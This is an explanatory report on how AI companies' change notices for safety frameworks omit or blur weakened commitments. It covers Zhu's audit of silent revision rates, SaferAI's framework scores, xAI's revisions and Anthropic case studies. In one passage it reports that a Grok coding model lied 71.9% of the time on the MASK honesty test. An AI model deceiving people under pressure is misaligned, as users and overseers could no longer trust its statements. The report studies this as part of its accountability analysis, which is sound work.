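# How AI developers should describe changes to their safety policies

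## What counts as a safety-relevant change, and how a notice can hide it

Companies that build large AI models publish safety documents that set out which dangers they test for, which protections they apply and what customers may do with their models. They revise these documents often, usually with a change notice. A change notice is anything a developer publishes to tell readers that a policy or model has changed, from a long blog post to one line in a list. Readers who do not compare the old and new versions word by word depend on the notice to learn what the developer has promised and what it has stopped promising.

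### The documents and their readers

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe AI risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In most frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and tests its models against it. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer promises to tighten security against theft of any model that reaches the threshold and to limit what users can get that model to do. Nine of the twelve companies also promise to hold back deployment if the safeguards are not ready. All twelve describe how they will update their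 policies, so revising a policy does not in itself break a promise.

A model card accompanies a particular model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- or two-page record of the model's intended uses, test results and limits, with a template that already had a field for how a version differs from earlier ones. Developers call the longer version for a whole product a system card. A usage policy contains the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. A release note is a short public entry on what changed in a product or model on a given date.

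Two other documents, the changelog and the redline, exist only to record changes. A changelog is a dated list of the changes between versions. Keep a Changelog (2026), a guide for software projects, distinguishes this complete running record from release notes, which announce the main changes in a single release, often in a marketing voice. A redline is a copy of the document that marks every word added or deleted since the last version. It is the hardest kind of notice to hide anything in, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an audit of successive safety frameworks, points out that the marks do not show which edits matter or whether they loosen or tighten the policy.

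One framework can have several of these notices at once, so two people who have both "read the notice" can have read different things. Anthropic's (2026) web page for its framework has a dated list of versions going back to September 2023, redlines for some of them, and a short note on each recent update, and the policy document has its own changelog. Other developers rely more on an announcement post. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, lists improvements with a few paragraphs of explanation.

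Readers want different things from what a developer publishes. Chatbot users are most likely to see a release note, and want to know whether the product will work differently for them. Business customers read usage policies and model cards before they build on a model. Governments use these documents too. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), US federal agencies must now request an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card from vendors of large language models. Journalists often work from the announcement post and repeat its wording to people who will never read the policy. Researchers and regulators need the exact text to compare it with earlier versions and with what the developer does. Investors may also care about a promise to delay a release, because keeping it would mean forgoing revenue.

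It is easy to forget employees, who have to carry out the policy and may be the first to see a breach. Anthropic has a procedure for staff to ask informally about potential violations of its framework, but this is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a rule has changed.

It is doubtful that existing documents serve all these people. Mitchell and colleagues listed "impacted individuals" among the readers of a model card, but *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

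### Real effect

The real effect of a change is the difference it makes to what the developer is allowed to do, what it is required to do, and what it does in practice. A change can loosen the policy by removing a requirement or allowing something previously prohibited, or tighten it by adding a requirement or prohibiting something previously allowed.

To find what an edit changes on paper, a reader can compare the two versions of the sentence and look for conduct that complies with one and breaches the other. For example, a developer might replace "we will test each model every month" with "we will test each model every quarter". Letting ten weeks pass between tests would breach the old sentence but comply with the new one, so the developer may now leave up to three months between tests instead of one. If no such conduct exists, because the developer has only renumbered a section or swapped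 one word for another of the same strength, the edit doesn't change what the developer is committed to.

A material change is one that could alter a reasonable reader's judgement or decision, though laws define the word in their own ways. A change in what a developer owes is usually material in this sense, but a tiny one may alter nobody's decision. Zhu chose a more mechanical rule so that a coder could apply it sentence by sentence. He defines a commitment as a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice at any strength, and he counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment. He rejected counting every edit because that would mix rewording with changes of obligation. A drawback of his rule is that it gives a small change in a minor commitment the same weight as the loss of a major one.

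### The parts of a commitment

A commitment has several parts that can move independently. The table gives an invented example for each.

| Part | Before | After | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what the rule covers | "We will test every model we use or sell." | "We will test every model we sell." | The developer may use untested models inside the company. |
| The threshold | "Extra safeguards apply once a model gives a novice measurable help in making a pathogen." | "Extra safeguards apply once a model enables a novice to make a pathogen." | The developer may wait for a more dangerous model before it acts. |
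| The safeguard required | "We will block answers on pathogen design." | "We will monitor answers on pathogen design." | The developer may let the model answer and review the exchange later. |
| Modal force | "We will delay release until the safeguards work." | "We aim to delay release until the safeguards work." | The developer may release first without breaking a promise. |
| The deadline | "We will publish test results before release." | "We will publish test results after release." | The developer may sell the model for months without publishing results. |
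| Who decides | "The board must approve each release." | "The chief executive must approve each release." | The developer need no longer persuade its board. |
| Who checks | "An outside laboratory will repeat our tests." | "A separate internal team will repeat our tests." | Nobody outside the company need see the tests. |

Modal force, or how strongly a sentence binds its author, is what people learn to look for first. For internet standards, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines "must" as an absolute requirement, "should" as a rule that one may set aside for valid reasons after weighing the consequences, and "may" as truly optional. Standards writers are supposed to include a sentence adopting these definitions. Without such a sentence in a safety framework, a reader has to guess how binding "should" is. Zhu ranks wording in four levels, from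 strongest to weakest: "must", "will" and "commit to"; "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to"; "may", "could" and "consider"; and "recommend" and "encourage". He puts plain present-tense statements ("we test every model") in the top level because, in a policy document, they describe a standing practice.

Only one of the table's seven rows concerns a change of verb. A reader who searches the new version for "will" changed to "may" would miss the other six, and Zhu rejected a count based on verbs alone for this reason. His six features divide changes slightly differently from the table. One covers the actor, including the addition or removal of a third party, and separate ones cover what the developer discloses and the consequence that a test result triggers.

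Small words can also determine what a rule covers. Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as part of the rule, so dropping an item is material, while a list that follows "for example" only illustrates the rule. If a developer cuts "including cyberattacks" from "we will test for severe risks, including cyberattacks", it may still test for cyberattacks, and may even think "severe risks" covers them, but it no longer guarantees that it will.

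Some changes are hard to classify as weakening or strengthening a policy. A developer might replace "twice as fast as last year" with "substantially faster" in a threshold. The new wording makes it harder for an outsider to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and so leaves more to the developer's judgement, but it doesn't measurably raise or lower the threshold. A single revision can also strengthen a policy in one respect and weaken it in another, as when a developer goes from testing its largest models monthly to testing all its models yearly. Zhu codes such mixed changes as weakenings and flags them. The rule is defensible, since a loss in one respect is still a loss, but it tilts totals towards weakening, so readers should ask how many mixed cases the totals contain.

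### Misleading without a false sentence

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using truthful statements to create a misleading impression. It distinguishes this from lying by omission, where a person passively leaves out something relevant, and from actively using false statements. Its subjects were negotiators, who have a motive to deceive. A change notice can mislead readers in the same way without its author intending it, for instance because the author was thinking about the new parts of the policy and forgot the old ones.

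An invented revision shows the main ways this happens. Version 1 of a framework contains the sentence "An outside laboratory will test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before we release it." In version 2, the sentence becomes "We may ask an outside laboratory to test models that differ substantially from earlier ones." The developer can now release any model without an outside test.

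The simplest way to hide a change is to leave it out of the notice. The changelog has three entries, on staff training, a renamed committee and a corrected date, but none on the change to outside testing. Keep a Changelog warns that a changelog that lists only some changes can be as misleading as no changelog, because readers assume it is complete.

A developer may also call the change a clarification, as in "We have clarified the role of outside laboratories." This is difficult to dispute, since most policies are ambiguous somewhere. Suppose version 1 left open whether an updated model counts as a "new model". A developer that now excludes updates has resolved the ambiguity, but it has also freed itself from a duty that a careful reader thought it had. Standards bodies have had to distinguish clarifications from substantive changes in their own documents. *Coalescing Substantive Change and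 the Classes of Changes*, a 2014 message on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, separates clarifications that don't change a standard's technical content from corrections that may affect whether someone conforms to it. By that division, a change to a safety framework is a clarification only if, under every reasonable reading of the old text, it neither allows conduct that was forbidden nor forbids conduct that was allowed.

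A third notice gives the new rule without the old one: "Outside laboratories may now test models that differ substantially from earlier ones." Someone who never saw version 1 would think the developer had added a safeguard. Every word is accurate, but readers would need the missing sentence from version 1 to see that the developer has given something up.

A list of improvements can hide a loss. The notice "Version 2 adds quarterly risk reports, a hotline for staff and new tests for cyberattacks" leaves out the same fact as the thin changelog did, but it is more misleading, because a reader who sees three improvements in a row will probably assume that the parts of the policy the notice doesn't mention improved too.

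Moving a commitment to another document is a less clear case. "Our testing procedures now appear in a separate Testing Standard" may describe a routine reorganization. Its importance depends on whether the public can read the new document, whether the commitment still uses the word "will", and whether the developer must announce changes to the new document as it does changes to the framework. Zhu codes relocation separately, and that code also covers a commitment that remains only in a section of non-binding recommendations, but he groups relocations with weakenings in his totals. That grouping seems right for a move into recommendations, but more debatable for a move into a public document with the same wording and revision rules.

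The last of the six gives a reason but no direction: "Because the science of outside testing has advanced, we have revised our approach to it." The reader learns the subject and the motive, and could reasonably guess that the developer now does more outside testing. Zhu's coding has a middle category for notices like this. A change is announced if someone reading only the notice would learn which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the notice identifies the commitment, or its class, but not the direction or substance of the change. It is a silent change if a notice exists but does not identify even the class. The class must be specific enough for a reader to find the affected sentences, so a line about "refined processes" does not identify one.

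None of these categories depends on motive. Zhu treats silence as a property of the public record and does not infer intent from it. Accounting scholars face the same uncertainty about motive in company reports. *Discretionary disclosure strategies in corporate narratives*, by Merkl-Davies and Brennan, reviews research on whether managers use their freedom over wording to give investors useful information or to manage investors' impressions.

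### A change of text and a change of practice

Comparing the old and new sentences shows only what the developer has committed to in writing. The text can change without any change in what the developer's staff do, and vice versa.

In the invented revision, the developer might continue to send every model to the outside laboratory. It could then truthfully write in its notice that "this update does not change how we test". But readers have lost a promise, because the developer could stop next month without breaking its policy or publishing anything. Readers benefit from knowing about both the unchanged practice and the lost promise, and a notice that mentions only the practice will leave most of them believing that nothing has changed.

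A change in practice is harder to see from outside when the text stays the same. Once the text reads "we may ask an outside laboratory", the developer can go from asking every time to never asking, and no redline will show it. Vague safeguards allow the same drift. A company that has promised "appropriate security" can halve its security spending after a change of management and still argue that the security is appropriate. If the text is firm, an unannounced change of practice is a breach, and the developer has to restore the practice, admit the breach or revise the text. If it revises the text, the new version describes what staff already do, so whoever writes the notice may feel that there is little to announce. But for outside readers, the revision is the first sign that a promise has lapsed.

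Comparing two versions of a framework cannot show whether the developer followed either one. Zhu leaves model cards and system cards out of his audit because they report what a developer did at one point in time. A reader looking for a change in practice would have to compare those cards, which works only if the developer reports the same tests for each model.

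## Audits that compare successive safety frameworks with their change notices

Anyone can compare two versions of a framework and find changes missing from the notice, but measuring how often this happens takes more work. Zhu found in his September 2026 audit that developers fully announced only about a third of their material changes. He describes the audit as the first systematic attempt to count these omissions. Other researchers have compared versions to see whether frameworks are getting stronger or weaker, and watchdog groups log edits to policy pages as they happen.

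### Which revisions Zhu compared

Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. That gave him nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Developers had published a redline for five pairs (all Anthropic's), an itemised changelog for six and a prose announcement for four. For the other four, all xAI's, he found no notice.

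He traced twelve pairs sentence by sentence. He left out the redlined pairs, reasoning that a redline shows every change by definition. He also left out two others. He counted a sentence as a commitment only if the developer was its grammatical subject, and he excluded definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests. For each commitment in the earlier version, he looked for the passage on the same subject in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. He then searched the later version for commitments with no counterpart in the earlier one. The resulting table had 710 rows.

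A change to one of Microsoft's commitments illustrates the procedure. Microsoft's first framework said "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" about improving the document. This counts as a commitment because "we" refers to Microsoft and "will" is in the top level of modal force. The corresponding sentence in the February 2026 version begins "At least every twelve months". The verb is the same, but Microsoft may now let eleven months pass between discussions, which would have breached the original commitment. Zhu therefore coded the change as material and as a weakening.

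The next step was to read Microsoft's notice alone, as someone without the two texts would. One of the six items in its changelog is "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader could find the changed commitment from that line, so the change is not silent, and it was first coded as announced. But "adjusting" could mean more often or less often, and the change was rated only partially announced in all three repeat codings, so Zhu changed the code. A reader might well assume that regulators had demanded more frequent reviews. But the European Union's code of practice sets a minimum of one every twelve months, which is less often than Microsoft had promised.

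### What he counted

Eight of the twelve pairs came with a notice, and those eight pairs contain 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and left 118 unmentioned. Zhu calculates two "silent revision rates" from these counts. The strict rate includes both partially announced and unmentioned changes, which gives (118 + 134) / 392, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate includes only unmentioned changes, which gives 118 / 392, or 30% (95% confidence interval 26% to 35%).

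| Revision | Notice | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
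| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

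Microsoft has the worst rate, but it is based on only 21 changes, so its interval is wide, from 65% to 95%. Naver's figure for additions is too high because its 2024 framework survives in English only as a summary page. xAI has dashes instead of a rate because it published no notice to compare with the text. The dashes don't indicate a better result than Microsoft's, since xAI didn't tell readers about any of the changes.

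Longer notices did not announce a larger share of the changes. Anthropic's notice for version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words and fully announces a third of them, while Google DeepMind's for version 3.1 has 358 words and fully announces just over half, the best result of the eight. Lists did a little better than prose (61% against 70% on the strict rate), but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance. Zhu also reports that the rate falls as the number of separate items in a notice rises (rank correlation −0.58), but the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when he divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

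A test on one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, is more convincing because it compares different kinds of notice for the same revision. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marks all five, but the changelog and short web note published with it fully announce only three. However, the test covers a single small revision by a developer that already takes more trouble than most.

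Zhu found that developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 cases, or 75% of the material changes to existing commitments. That percentage excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. With those included, the 230 cases make up just under half of all material changes. These counts don't measure whether frameworks became weaker overall, or by how much, because nobody has weighed the importance of what developers added against what they took away.

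The strict rate supports the most damaging claim about developers, that they are less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By that measure, notices failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The gap almost disappears on the lenient rate, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the subjects of weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but were less likely to state the direction of the change when it was a weakening.

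Much of the gap also comes from one company. In its two revisions, Google DeepMind fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, Zhu's strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, and the second rate is based on only 37 strengthenings. Zhu reports that the gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, but several of those pairs contain four strengthenings or fewer. The evidence is therefore strong for Google DeepMind but weak for the industry as a whole.

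### How far the coding can be trusted

Almost all the coders were language models. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the first pass, repeated it three times and later recoded the disputed rows without access to the earlier codes. Zhu, who wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis to test, settled the disagreements. No other person coded anything, which he calls the study's most important limitation. A smaller concern is that Anthropic is one of the audited companies.

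Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between coders and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Their agreement with Zhu was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on whether it was a weakening, a strengthening or something else. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was 0.59 and 0.60, below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

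Most of those disputes were over whether a vague line in a notice amounts to a full or a partial announcement. Moving that boundary changes the strict rate by a few points (52% and 55% for the two models on the sample, against 58% for Zhu). The lenient rate has been less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, because he decided that many notices he had called silent did at least point to the right class of commitment. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, provided one adds that the notices hinted at half of the changes it counts.

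The rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a developer rewrites a section with six commitments and its notice describes only the general theme, the audit may count six changes as partially announced. Zhu recalculated the strict rate by section, counting a section as announced if the notice fully announced any change in it, and got 49%. The study also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether banks or drug companies would do better on the same test.

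### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Zhu's method shows the direction of each change but not how good the framework was to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the quality of the same documents. The researchers, from the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that they drew from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its own decisions. These four areas have equal weight. Scores for each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores.

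The scores are low. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A developer that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a good deal by borrowing from each other. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which had promised a framework but not published one, got no score. Neither did DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had never promised one.

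The researchers say that they score whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is, and that other evaluators might reasonably give different scores. They also take the text at face value, so a developer with a well-written framework can score well even if it behaves badly.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, which let the researchers see which scores fell. In Google DeepMind's version 3.0, of September 2025, they found five kinds of loss:

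- Version 2.0 listed what the company would monitor after release, including incidents of misuse and results of continued testing. Version 3.0 has only "post-market monitoring".
- The company had written that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated". It now "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- Several capability thresholds became less precise. Two separate thresholds for cyberattacks, for example, became one.
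- The company may now take account of how little risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose when it decides on a release.
- Three named internal councils became an "appropriate governance function".

Stelling and colleagues say that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has learned something or relaxed its standards. Google DeepMind did publish a post about version 3.0 of its safety framework, whose title began with "Strengthening". According to Zhu, the company wrote in the post that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels.

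Zhu is right to code one of those sharpened definitions as a weakening, but the note on the change omits the best reason for doing so. Version 2.0 set a threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" to do so, compared with "historical rates". Zhu records a weakening because the figure was removed. A defender of Google DeepMind could reply that "e.g. 2x" was only an illustration, and that under Zhu's own rules, dropping an illustration is not material. But the company also dropped "can", so a model that is able to speed up research this much no longer crosses the threshold until someone has used it that way.

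Scores can also track change over time without a sentence-by-sentence comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on a wider range of practices. Between its last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These rankings don't show what either company rewrote, and a company's rank can also change because its rivals have improved or got worse.

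### The xAI revision, clause by clause

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, published xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) in February and promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had missed its deadline of 10 May, according to The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed on 20 August. Several promises had lost force by then. Red teams, in the first row of the table, are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

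| Subject | February draft | August version | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the safeguards | "we will subject Grok" to tests by "internal and qualified external red teams" | "we continually evaluate and improve robustness to adversarial attacks" | xAI need no longer use outside testers. |
| Telling the police about an imminent threat | "We would immediately notify" | "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify" | xAI may decide to tell nobody. |
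| Users involved in a harmful event | "we would take steps to isolate and revoke access" | "we may take steps to isolate and revoke access" | xAI may leave the accounts open. |
| A system that makes a catastrophe more likely | "we would temporarily fully shut down" | "we may temporarily fully shut down" | xAI may keep the system running. |
| Review after the event | "We would perform a post-mortem" | "We may perform a post-mortem" | xAI may skip the review. |
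| Changes to tests and thresholds for misuse | "we will make any material changes public within a reasonable period" | "We may revise this list of benchmarks periodically" | xAI no longer promises to announce such changes. |

Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, audit, escalation and information sharing because of the first two rows and the general move from "would" to "may". They contrast the dropped promise of outside testing with a sentence in the August version that xAI "may also provide" outside red teams with unredacted versions of its publications. But that sentence already had "may" in the draft, so the commitment was not lost there. Zhu treats disclosure and testing as separate commitments, and codes the testing commitment as weakened because it no longer includes an outside party. Zhu's reading is better, and both audits agree that xAI dropped the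 outside tests.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to change notices. In February, xAI committed to telling the public about material changes to its tests and thresholds. By August, it had removed that commitment, and no notice mentioned the removal. xAI still wrote that it "intend[s] to publish updates" to the framework, but it could do so by publishing a new version with no list of changes.

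In xAI's defence, the draft's "would" clauses were softer than they look, because the draft introduced the whole list as steps that xAI would "potentially" take. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it committed xAI to nothing about the version of Grok that people were using. The August version covers current models, and some of its language is firmer. It says that xAI "has implemented" information security standards that it had previously intended to implement, and that xAI uses filters for dangerous biology and chemistry that it had previously said it "may potentially utilize". Zhu's count for this revision, 17 weakenings against 10 strengthenings and 7 additions, reflects this mix of changes better than the table above, which lists only losses.

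The thresholds changed in both directions. The draft had a table of example limits on dangerous capabilities, with the values still marked "X%". In August xAI dropped those limits and adopted two firm rules on behaviour. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The criticism had appeared on another site a week earlier, and xAI had not replied.

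The MASK rule also shows what a comparison of texts will miss. The new text looked like an improvement because it replaced a placeholder with a number. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

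xAI has revised the framework twice more without a notice. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), of 30 December, has a new title and a statement that it complies with California's law on frontier AI, and Zhu found only one weakening in it. He found 24 in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), of 30 June. In that version the company replaced the MASK limit with a general test of whether each risk is acceptable, and told readers to "expect significant changes" in future.

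### Trackers of policy pages

An audit like Zhu's comes out months or years after the revisions, but watchdog groups work faster. The Midas Project's Watchtower, a public dashboard, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and cases where a company appears to have broken its own rules. Zhu used trackers to find versions but never as his only evidence. He notes that Watchtower has no defined measure and no test of whether two people would log the same things, so it is useful for finding cases but not for estimating how often they occur.

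Trackers also cover documents outside the framework. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports The Midas Project's discovery that Anthropic had deleted voluntary pledges from its transparency page, including one to share information on managing AI risks. Anthropic appears to have given no notice and did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Zhu's corpus does not include that page, so his totals exclude the deletion.

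Developers have replied to some of The Midas Project's findings, but the replies concern compliance, not change notices. According to Gallagher, Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored more than twice as high as the earlier Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. In a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" about when certain safeguards were due, but two outside analysts disagreed. Both disputes were about what unchanged text required, which comparing versions can't settle.

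Zhu found nine framework files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Some edits of this kind are visible only to someone who saved the old file. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from the sentence that defines its framework's scope, so the framework now covered only models that exceeded existing frontier models, not those that equaled them. Anyone who cited "version 1.1" after that could have meant either text.

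Automated archives can catch such replacements. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from twelve generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, and ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* follows 59 AI platforms, including their safety frameworks. These archives can detect a changed page within hours, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

### Zhu's proposal

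Zhu thinks the developer should do that work, since it knows what it changed. He proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require a developer revising its framework to list each material change to a commitment, and the change's direction, in a form readers can check against the text. He argues that existing rules in California and the European Union require less. A developer can comply by explaining why it revised the framework, or by describing in general terms how it did, and still leave readers to find the individual changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's rule took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, though he rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

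He thinks a redline would automatically meet the duty. That seems too generous, since under his proposal developers should give the direction of each change. In the Anthropic revision he traced, readers could not learn the direction of two of the five changes from the redline or the other notices.

He also suggests that the European Union's AI Office could calculate silent revision rates itself, since it already receives each new version from developers that have signed its code of practice. He advises researchers who score frameworks to name the version they scored and to score again after each revision. Stelling and colleagues name the version they scored. They gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026.

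## Case studies of changes that were left out of the notice or called minor

Zhu's totals don't show how developers replied when someone noticed an omission. Three revisions from 2025 are documented well enough to examine those replies closely. Anthropic revised its framework on 31 March and 14 May, and OpenAI revised its own on 15 April. Zhu traced only the OpenAI revision sentence by sentence.

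### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In March 2025, all its models were at ASL-2. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and a more dangerous one would need ASL-4.

In the first version of the framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a news report from May 2025, says Anthropic had promised to set the capability thresholds for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to write "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to those thresholds. Without such tests, a developer could build a model that needs ASL-4 safeguards and not recognise it.

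Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets a looser requirement instead. When Anthropic upgrades a model's safeguards, it will "in parallel" add any thresholds for which the new safeguards would be too weak, and check that the model is far enough below them. Anthropic may therefore build a model that needs ASL-3 before deciding how to test for ASL-4. It may also leave the ASL-4 safeguards undefined until just before it trains or deploys a model that needs them. Anthropic still did some planning ahead in the same revision. It added a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, and said it expected that threshold to require ASL-4.

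On its web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying which Capability Thresholds would require enhanced safeguards". It listed three changes: the new weapons threshold, the division of its threshold for automated AI research into two, and a "general commitment to reevaluate" the thresholds at each upgrade. The last of these replaced the 2023 promise, but the page did not mention that the promise had been dropped.

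Anthropic was more candid in the changelog at the back of the policy, where it wrote, "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" (N+1 means whichever level comes next). The sentence was already in the file dated 31 March, so Anthropic did not add it in response to criticism. But it was easy to miss, because it comes second in a paragraph headed "Iterative Commitment", in an entry that begins with the statement that the update "clarifies" the thresholds. In the entry for the previous version, Anthropic also reported removing a commitment under a heading that begins with "Clarified". That commitment was to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

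Anthropic said it dropped the promise because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. This reason has some merit, since a model could cross the threshold for automating research while remaining far below the one for weapons, making it unclear what "the next level" refers to. But Anthropic could have kept the promise one threshold at a time, for instance by writing the tests for the higher weapons threshold before training a model that crosses the lower one, and the changelog gives no argument against doing so.

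It is harder to establish what a redline would have shown. Anthropic's page now links to a redline for version 2.2 but not for 2.1, although Zhu's count of five redlined revisions implies that he found one for 2.1. The redline for version 2.2 would not show the removal, because Anthropic had already dropped the promise in version 2.1.

Obsolete published its report on 22 May 2025, more than seven weeks after the March revision and on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest promises, since the company's current policy did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels mean. Anthropic did announce in October 2024 that it would stop relying on tests specified in advance, but the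 reply was incomplete because Anthropic's own changelog dates the decision to drop the promise to March 2025.

After publication, Anthropic contacted Obsolete again to say that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this response to the article and replied that the policy included the thresholds but not the warning sign evaluations. It also added a correction saying that the version history on the web page did not flag the change, but a redline linked from that page discussed it. A reader then commented that the article should say plainly that Anthropic had put the change in its changelog. The reader was right. "Quietly" is too strong a word for a change that Anthropic explained in the policy itself, though the criticism of the web note still stands.

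The spokesperson also rejected the idea that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Obsolete suggested that Anthropic should clearly flag any change important enough to need the Trust's approval. That test wouldn't separate large changes from small ones, because the policy has the board consult the Trust on every change and doesn't require the Trust's approval for any of them.

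### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Version 2.2 concerned the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most people who might try to steal the weights, including criminal groups, terrorists and its own employees. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic rewrote a footnote that qualifies the word "employees".

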